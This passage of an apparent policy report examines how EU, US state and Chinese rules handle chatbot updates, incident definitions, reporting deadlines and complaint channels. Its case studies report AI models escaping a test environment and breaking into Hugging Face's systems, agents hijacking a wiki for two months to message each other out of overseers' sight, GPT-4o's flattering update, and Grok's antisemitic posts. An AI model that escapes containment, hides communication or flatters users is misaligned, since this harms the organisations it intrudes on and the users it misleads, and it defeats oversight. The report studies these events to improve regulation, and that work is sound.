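Companies might also choose the type of change that looks smallest. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a deployer could change a system's behaviour with prompts instead of further training, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. The Act gives that argument little support, because its definition of substantial modification concerns compliance and purpose and does not mention technique. But a regulator may never find out that the prompts were changed.

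Minor updates can also add up to a substantial change, and CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require periodic checks for this. It also recommends leaving routine updates outside the rule, so that companies do not put off improvements for fear of a new assessment. That recommendation suits the interests of Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, but frequent reassessment could delay safety fixes. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject.

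The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk regime, but Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that they did not change the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight for the listed uses. The delay makes little difference for most chatbots, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system and has no original assessment of its purpose to compare an update with.

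### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models are different. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its main pre-training run. Anything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's life. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously, which may include more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

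The Commission's preliminary guidelines were stricter. They would have counted a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used in training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, notes that the final text applies a compute threshold only to other companies that modify the model.

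Such a company becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission presumes this when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for other models.

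Oddly, this fallback can put a modification above the threshold only because the company making it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another company uses 5 × 10²⁴ to modify it. If the company knows the original figure, its threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁵, and the modification falls well below it. If not, the company has to use a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which the same modification exceeds.

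A modifier that becomes a provider generally has duties only for its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications would reach the threshold at that time. When a customer trains a model through the original provider's service, it is often unclear who counts as the modifier. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor.

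Computing power is easy to count, but it measures the effort behind a change more than the effect. A short round of training could weaken a model's refusals, and new standing instructions require no training at all. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that whether a change is significant under the guidelines remains a case-by-case question. An official could therefore examine a change below the computing threshold, but would first need some reason to suspect a particular company.

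### Safety reports under the EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to testing the effects of a change. The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They agree to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined that explanation. Further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, or a serious incident may provide such grounds.

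If a deliberate change makes an update necessary, the company must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code can therefore cover any kind of technical change, including new tools that need no training. But the company is the first to judge whether a change is material, and it may use the same tests that failed to detect the problem.

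### Amended filings in China

China mainly requires companies to keep the register accurate. The filing procedure comes from the country's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and Article 24 gives a company ten working days to amend its filing after the filed information changes. That information includes the type of algorithm, the area of use and the company's self-assessment report.

The duty therefore applies after the change, and only if the change makes the filing out of date. Separate Chinese rules from 2018 require a security assessment when new technology greatly alters a service's capacity to influence opinion or mobilise people. That test is more directly about risk, but a modest change in a chatbot's tone might not meet it.

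### Approving changes in advance

American medical-device regulators can approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the plan that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed for software that learns from data. The manufacturer states which changes it expects to make and how it will control them so that the device stays safe and effective, and it monitors performance in use. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without a new application. Any other change falls under the ordinary rules, which may require a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

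A plan for software that reads chest scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it each quarter on images from new hospitals if it finds at least as many tumours as before in a fixed set of scans. This works because the software has one task and doctors can establish the right answer. Article 43(4) of the AI Act similarly exempts changes to a learning system from a new assessment if the provider set them out in the first one.

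General chatbots are harder to plan for. Ferrario considers it unworkable in practice to anticipate every permissible change even to a high-risk system, and sees the greatest difficulty with generative systems. A provider could still commit to a procedure without predicting each update. For example, it might agree to run certain tests whenever it changes the training rewards, and to release the update to a small group first.

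A change within an approved plan can still mislead the people who rely on the system. Ferrario and Hatherley call it "update opacity" when experts cannot explain why a new version gives a different answer to the same input. A doctor who has learned when to distrust a tool may keep distrusting it in the wrong cases after an update. The provider may not have kept a useful record of the change, or the doctor may have no time to read one during an emergency. Notices about every update would overwhelm users, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing only changes large enough to affect how much people should rely on the system. Regulators could write that condition into an approved plan.

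### Two hard cases

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The new version agreed with users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

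The update had passed OpenAI's checks, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday the company could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

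In the Grok case, the system's behaviour changed without retraining. On the night of 7 July 2025, Grok's maker, xAI, changed the software that supplied instructions to the Grok account on the social network X. The next day the account posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said that the change had been active for 16 hours and had nothing to do with the underlying model. The instructions it blamed included ones telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist.

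Outsiders had some warning, because xAI was already publishing Grok's main instructions. Readers could see a line, added shortly before, that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. But xAI's later explanation concerned other instructions, which reached the account through a different part of the software, so the published instructions did not include everything the system received.

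None of the EU tests applied to either case at the time, because neither the high-risk rules nor the duties on general-purpose models had taken effect. Providers of models already on the market when those duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The table assumes that every rule was in force, both models posed systemic risk, both companies had signed the code and both services were on China's register.

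| Test | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification | No review, because a general chatbot is not high-risk | No review, for the same reason |
| Compute threshold | No review, because OpenAI changed its own model | No review, because xAI changed its own product without training |
| Code of practice | Before release only if OpenAI judged the change material, otherwise possibly from 27 April | Before release only if xAI judged the change material, otherwise possibly from 8 July |
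| Amended Chinese filing | Within ten working days, if the filed details had changed | Within ten working days, if the filed details had changed |
| Approved change plan | Before release, if the plan required a test for flattery | Before release, if the plan restricted changes to instructions |

The Chinese deadline of ten working days would have come too late in both cases, since each company reversed its change well before then. The code probably would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI considered it minor. Even afterwards, the AI Office would have had to show that flattery affected a systemic risk. The code names harmful manipulation as one such risk, but a chatbot that flatters people because of a training mistake fits that description poorly. Grok's posts raise a similar problem, because hate speech is not among the four risks the code names.

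An approved change plan has the best chance of stopping a release, but its value depends on the tests it includes. A plan built from OpenAI's usual tests would have let its April 2025 update through. A plan for Grok would have been easier to write, because the regulator wouldn't have to predict exactly what the chatbot will say. It can require that a second person approve any new instruction and that the company test the instruction on hostile posts before it goes live.

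The only warning before the GPT-4o release came from testers who thought something was wrong. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery, to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. A regulator could go further and require providers to record testers' objections at every release, along with who overruled them and why. This would take little effort, and officials could examine the records whether or not the change met any legal threshold.

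## What counts as a reportable incident

A provider that changes its product without needing a new assessment may still have to tell a regulator if something then goes wrong. That depends mainly on how the law defines an incident. The definition gets less attention than the reporting deadlines, but a company has no deadline to meet if it decides that an event falls outside the definition.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

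An incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. A near miss is a specific occasion when harm almost happened. The EU's code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

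In the invented case of the cleaning-advice chatbot, the faulty filter is a hazard from the day the company installs it. If a user reads the dangerous advice and opens both bottles but calls the poison centre before mixing them, that is a near miss. If the user mixes them and coughs for an hour, that is an incident, and if the user suffers lasting lung damage, it is a serious incident.

EU law requires reports only of serious incidents. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

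- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition includes harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", so bad advice can count even if the user was the one who acted on it. A disruption must be "irreversible" to count, so a large power cut that engineers repair by evening may not qualify on that ground, although it would still count if somebody died.

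California, New York and Illinois use the term "critical safety incident" and set a much higher bar. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results;
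- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes a very similar list in New York. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins considers the reporting duties in all three states similar enough that companies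 will need only modest adjustments.

The same event can be classified differently under the European and American definitions. If the cleaning advice killed one user, the death would be a serious incident in the EU but not a critical safety incident in Illinois, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

The rule on deception is the exception because it makes one kind of hazard reportable even when no harm has occurred. Under the EU code, a company reporting a serious incident must also describe any pattern of near misses that it can reasonably connect with that incident. Near misses alone, however many there are, do not require a report.

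### Who must report, and how quickly

Under *Article 55* of the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents, document them and tell the AI Office about them "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, so the code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that the Commission issued a standard form on 4 November 2025, which providers can use to show that they have complied. Filing the form is not an admission of wrongdoing.

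The reporting duty in the European Commission's *Article 73* applies to high-risk systems. It formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, but probably has little practical effect yet because the main high-risk rules do not start until December 2027. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on this duty by 2 August 2025. The draft guidance, announced on 26 September in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), does not cover reports under Article 55. Providers of general-purpose models therefore have to rely on the code and its form, but Latham & Watkins' *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice* notes that the code does not settle the criteria for reporting.

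In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The table draws on the official texts for the EU and Illinois, CounselStack's copy of California's statute, and a close restatement of New York's law by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

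| Law | Who must report | To whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident in which the model was involved | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations |
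| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | At most 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
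| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | An office of the Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | A critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred |

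A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. All three American laws also require a warning to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The reporting deadlines run from different points. Under the code, the deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after it learns of the accident. Under Article 73, the outer limit runs from the day the provider learns of the incident, but the provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident. In New York and Illinois, the deadline can start running once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. California's law refers only to "discovering" the incident, which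 gives a company more room to argue that it was still investigating.

Under the code, providers report an incident in stages. If a provider learns on 1 March that its model played a part in a death, it must send a first report by 11 March covering the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the provider's response. It must then send an update at least every four weeks, starting by 8 April, until the incident is resolved. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July and must include an analysis of the root cause. The American forms require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

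Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before investigating an incident in any way that alters the system and could affect a later analysis of the causes. This matters for generative AI because engineers often diagnose a fault by changing the instructions or filters and seeing what happens.

In New York, every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalty for failing to do so, up to $1 million for a first violation, applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company would not face that penalty even if its model were very capable.

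### Three OpenAI cases

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and told law enforcement before either company knew who was responsible, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly, and the following week OpenAI said its models had caused it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported. None of these accounts mentions a report from OpenAI to the AI Office.

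The code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits this case best. Even if the count began only with OpenAI's public statement, the deadline would have passed in July. Article 55 already applied then, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. California's law was also in force, but it probably did not require a report. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own, but no account of the breach describes deaths, injuries or anything close to $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would have had to report under California's law only if the models had deceived it in a way that met the rule on deception.

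The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a monitor that sorts AI events into incidents and hazards. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* classifies the breach as an incident because harm occurred. The entry's AI-generated explanation describes the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure. That description does not establish that the breach meets the test in EU law, which requires the disruption to be both serious and irreversible.

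In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered the activity. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although Reuters had established that OpenAI's leaders knew weeks earlier. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which duty the report was meant to meet.

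The missing date matters because, if the five-day deadline applied and the leaders' knowledge counts as the company's, the time to report ran out before OpenAI spoke publicly. OpenAI may have filed in time and not announced it, or it may have filed only after the researchers' findings became public. Regnier also said that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take, which suggests that officials are reading the substance of the report. The Commission was still questioning OpenAI in November.

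The third case is a June 2026 breach of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. LawAI noted that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. The breach could not be reported under Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems and requires reports to go to the member state where the incident occurred. Article 55 applies regardless of where an incident occurs, and the breach could fall under the code's heading for serious cybersecurity breaches. It fits the fundamental rights heading less well because that heading concerns obligations under EU law, and the portal belongs to the Australian government. In the American states, a privacy breach that caused no death or injury would count only if the rule on deception applied.

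None of the duties in the table requires a developer to warn the organisation whose systems its model has entered, though data-protection or cybersecurity law may require it. A foreign government that relied only on AI incident reporting might never hear about such a breach, because the reports go to the developer's regulators.

### Models that are not yet on the market

The Hugging Face case started a legal dispute because at least one of the models had not been released. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the breach probably doesn't fall under any EU reporting duty. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Küsters reads Article 55 as applying only to providers of models already on the market.

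The Act's definitions support Küsters. The Act defines a provider as one that places its model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market entry. An unreleased research model therefore seems to fall outside Article 55, even without the general exclusion in Article 2(8).

The text also supports counting incidents that happen before a model's release. Under Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and development usually comes before release. Article 55 itself requires providers to assess risks that may stem from development. Companies that sign the code commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the code describes as including development before a model reaches the market. The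 European Commission's 2025 guidelines also start that lifecycle at the main pre-training run.

These passages are weaker than they look, because a recital cannot create a duty and the code is voluntary. Where the code uses a term that the Act defines, the Act's definition prevails. The references to a lifecycle make most sense for a model that the company eventually releases, because its development is then part of the history of a product on the market. They are much harder to apply to a model that is never released.

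The models' accidental escape onto the internet does not fit the Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions, which is a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data and check compliance. If it did, one could argue that the Article 2(8) exemption ended at that point, because the exemption does not cover such testing.

The Hugging Face case is easier to decide because one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that this is a released product, available in Europe, whose provider has reporting duties. OpenAI has said that an internal research model was mainly responsible, but the duty still applies because the code covers incidents in which a model's involvement led to harm directly or indirectly.

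OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. However, when the code refers to a model in the context of assessing systemic risk, it generally includes versions of the most advanced models with few or no safeguards. OpenAI would therefore have little basis for arguing that the version of Sol involved doesn't count because it was not the one on sale. If the breach counts as a serious incident, OpenAI probably had a duty to report it because Sol was involved. Küsters would probably be right if only the research model had taken part.

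The exclusion leaves a large gap, because companies run their most demanding tests before release, sometimes with the safeguards off. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. Küsters suggests the Commission could close the gap through the code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate reporting channel. But if the Act does exclude unreleased models, guidance cannot bring them in, and a binding duty to report would require amending the Act.

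The American laws cover unreleased models. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not it is on sale, and their definition of catastrophic risk covers development and storage. The incident forms also include a question about internal use. But the thresholds for harm are so high that an unreleased model could break into a company, as happened in July, without anyone having to report it. Europe's threshold for harm is lower, but its rules may not apply to an unreleased model.

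### Misbehaviour without measurable damage

In the wiki case, the agents spent two months on someone else's site doing something their developer did not intend. TNW points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which reporting deadline could apply.

On a strict reading of the Act, such an event is not a serious incident, because the definition requires the malfunction to lead to one of the four results, and misbehaviour is not one of them. The code's separate definition of a near miss supports this reading, since it would serve little purpose if an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't were already a serious incident.

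Two headings could apply even without measured loss. The heading for fundamental-rights obligations requires only a breach of the law, so it could cover agents publishing people's personal data. The code's heading for serious cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, and does not mention damage. Whether it covers the wiki case depends on how the agents got in, because breaking into a protected site is a breach but posting on a wiki that anyone can edit probably is not.

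The cybersecurity heading is open to challenge because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. A company could argue that a break-in counts only if it also leads to death, serious damage or another listed result. The Commission could reply that the code's drafters would not have set a five-day deadline for events that nobody has to report. That is a sensible reading of the code, but it may not justify a fine under the Act. Guidance on which kinds of break-in count as serious harm to property would help both sides.

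OpenAI's report on the wiki does not show that the law required one, because a company may report an event that it thinks falls outside the law, especially when the press already knows about it. OpenAI called the incident misalignment, meaning that the agents acted against their developer's intentions. It said the industry should agree on standards for reporting such events, and it promised a disclosure framework. A company's own framework could fill the gap for a while, but the company could change it at any time.

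### How broad the definition should be

A broad definition gives regulators earlier warnings but could bring in more reports than they can read carefully. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users (the April 2025 figure) had a reportable experience each week, OpenAI alone would file 500 reports a week. The AI Office's safety team had 38 staff in July 2026, according to Soares. Officials would have to skim most of the reports and could easily miss a serious one. Companies that fear penalties would add to the number by reporting anything doubtful.

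A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable but leaves out the events from which regulators could learn most. If regulators hear only about catastrophes, they have little chance to prevent them. The American definitions would probably have excluded all three OpenAI cases, unless the rule on deception applied. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also points to California's high threshold and adds that it is unclear what will follow from the reports.

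Published data cannot yet show which problem is worse. California's first summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no earlier one. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois' by January 2029. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, and the individual reports are exempt from public-records laws. In the EU, TNW describes OpenAI's filing on the wiki as the first serious-incident report since the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, but the Commission may hold others that it has not mentioned. Public incident databases usually start from press coverage, so their statistics don't measure how many incidents are reported to regulators.

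Even so, there is little sign that regulators are getting too many reports. The known failures so far are late or missing reports, which suggests that the definitions are too narrow or too vague. Everyday chatbot errors could overwhelm regulators, but companies could report those in bulk. The code already lets a company combine similar incidents in one report. New York and Illinois require large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summaries every three months, or on another agreed schedule. A regulator could similarly ask for a quarterly table of near misses, with counts and short descriptions, and reserve individual reports with short deadlines for serious cases.

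A good test for an individual report would be whether a model acted on somebody else's computer system in a way its developer did not intend. This test would cover the Hugging Face breach and the wiki without anyone having to estimate the damage, and it would also apply to unreleased models. It would include trivial errors, such as an agent posting a comment on the wrong page, so it would need an exception for mistakes that the developer corrects quickly and that affect nobody else.

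A definition only helps if the provider notices the event. In the wiki case, OpenAI's monitoring missed what outside researchers found. All the deadlines depend in some way on what the company knows, so a company with poor monitoring will have fewer to meet. To counter this, the code requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also help users and other companies report incidents, either to the signatory or directly to the authorities.

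## How regulators find and rank risks that providers do not report

Mandatory incident reports miss events that the provider overlooks, as in the wiki case, or does not consider reportable. Regulators therefore also rely on users, employees, business customers, scientists and journalists, and can search for faults themselves. Together these sources can produce more reports than officials have time to investigate, so regulators have to decide which to investigate first.

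### Complaints from the public

Users run into faults that a provider's tests did not cover. In the EU, any person or organisation can complain to the AI Office about a system that the Office alone supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says complainants need no professional connection to the provider. But under the rules of the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, they have to identify themselves, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail.

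The form accepts only alleged breaches of the AI Act, so it excludes early warnings about risks that break no rule. It also excludes the Act's duties on general-purpose models. These limits could block the Polish poison centre's complaint in the invented cleaning-advice case. The AI Office is the right authority, but its officials could act only under product-safety law or the duties on models, and the form excludes both. The Office would tell the centre that the case was outside its remit and, with the centre's consent, might pass it to a national authority.

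People also complain only about things they know have happened to them. The clearest evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, not generative AI. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must publish a bias audit of the tool and notify candidates in advance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

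In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. City officials had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made 12 test calls to the city's information line, 75 per cent of which never reached the department, according to N'dure's guide to the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller's review called the enforcement "ineffective".

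Two complaints in two years did not show that employers were obeying the law. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often did not know that software was screening them. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* adds that employers have broad discretion to decide whether the law covers them. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city has since committed to most of the audit's recommendations. N'dure reports that these commitments include checks that do not depend on a complaint.

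People using a chatbot at least know that they are using one, but they may not know that its advice is wrong or that the provider recently changed the chatbot.

In China, where people complain readily, the public made 19.46 million reports about unlawful or harmful online content of every kind in August 2025, according to the state news agency Xinhua's bulletin *今年8月全国受理网络违法和不良信息举报1946.4万件* (2025). Websites and platforms received 18.4 million of these and the authorities only about 1.06 million, so officials learn of most complaints through the companies that host the content, if at all. The monthly figures are not broken down by category, as *China — CIIRC online-report statistics* notes, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports concern AI.

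### Employees and business customers

Employees can warn a regulator before a fault harms anyone. They may know about poor test results, objections that managers overruled, or an incident with an unreleased model, which the EU's reporting duties may not cover.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider send reports and documents to the AI Office anonymously. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says that contractors and suppliers can use the tool as well as employees. Reports can cover breaches by model providers and by providers of the systems that the Office supervises. A secure inbox lets officials ask further questions without identifying the whistleblower, which makes a tip more useful than an unsigned letter.

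The Office should give whistleblowers feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A chatbot may have gone through several versions by then. Employees who report risks also put their careers at risk. The EU directive that protects whistleblowers against retaliation has fully covered reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work in the United States. AIWI thinks they may qualify for whistleblower protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial-markets regulator, but says they would need a lawyer. Employees also cannot report effects that their company never measured.

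A firm that builds products on another company's model can see how the model behaves across all its customers. If a new version suddenly gives worse answers, the firm may notice before any single user does. Article 89(2) of the AI Act allows such firms to complain to the European Commission about breaches of the Act's rules for models, including those on documentation, copyright, serious incidents and systemic risk. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires a reasoned complaint with enough information for officials to assess it.

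That standard is hard to meet for a firm that sees only the model's answers, because the provider holds the evidence of whether it assessed its risks properly. The firm must also give its name. The Commission keeps complaints confidential, but the provider might guess from the details who complained, and the firm depends on that provider for its product. Asking the provider privately for a fix, or switching to another model, will often look safer.

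| EU channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Anyone | Breaches involving systems that the AI Office alone supervises | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Firms whose system contains another company's general-purpose model | Breaches of the duties on those models | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models or of systems that the Office supervises | Yes |

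None of the three channels covers a university researcher who finds that a model gives dangerous help to criminals and suspects that its provider never tested for this. The researcher can still write to the AI Office, try to interest the office's scientific advisers, or publish the finding.

### Scientific advisers, researchers and the press

The EU's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Its members can recognise technical dangers that ordinary users would miss, and officials would find it hard to ignore a reasoned warning from their own advisers. But the members still need a source of information about those dangers. Alerts also concern models, so they are poorly suited to faults in a product's filter or standing instructions,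 such as the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts. When the European Commission began enforcement in August 2026, the panel had only recently held its first meeting.

Journalists and outside researchers can publish without showing that anyone broke a particular rule, and publicity can prompt a company to act before a regulator does. In March 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV exposed firms that used AI to make mass marketing calls with synthesised human voices. One of them began a full review and cooperated with regulators, according to the OECD's *CCTV Exposes AI-Powered Harassment Call Scandal* (2025). However, the press tends to cover strange or shocking failures at famous companies and may never report a dull fault in a little-known product.

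Databases that draw on news coverage inherit this bias, and they can also count enforcement as harm. For example, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on a Chinese enforcement campaign, *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). A regulator that publicises more of its work could therefore make incidents appear to increase.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used another public collection, the AI Incident Database, to examine who finds failures. From 1,365 records, they selected those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to oversight after release, and excluded scams, impersonation and other deliberate misuse. Companies' own monitoring had detected 24 of the remaining 480 incidents, or 5 per cent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had revealed the other 456.

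The researchers then used automated text analysis to look for evidence that companies had met various duties. For post-market monitoring under the AI Act, they classed 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others. They describe internal monitoring as a strong indicator of better compliance and plausibly a cause of it.

This comparison is largely circular, because the compliance score partly depended on how an incident came to light. A company that found its own fault earned credit for monitoring by that fact alone. A score that partly measures detection will almost always differ between groups sorted by detection, so the researchers' finding that the gap is extremely unlikely to be due to chance is unsurprising. The gap was much smaller, at 95.8 against 58.1 per cent, when they scored the incidents against a voluntary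 American framework, using a wider range of evidence such as recalls and public disclosures.

The figures do not show that companies broke the law either. Most of the incidents happened before the monitoring duty applied to anyone, and the researchers applied the duty to all 480 incidents even though it covers only high-risk systems. They classed 77.1 per cent as non-compliant because the public reports contained no evidence of monitoring, but a company may monitor its product carefully without telling journalists.

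The 5 per cent figure probably understates how much companies find, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, because a fault that a company detects and fixes quietly may never enter the database. Nobody knows how many such faults there are. The study supports the narrower claim that when a failure becomes public, someone outside the company has usually found it. An official who reads only providers' own reports will miss many of these cases.

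### China's 2026 campaign

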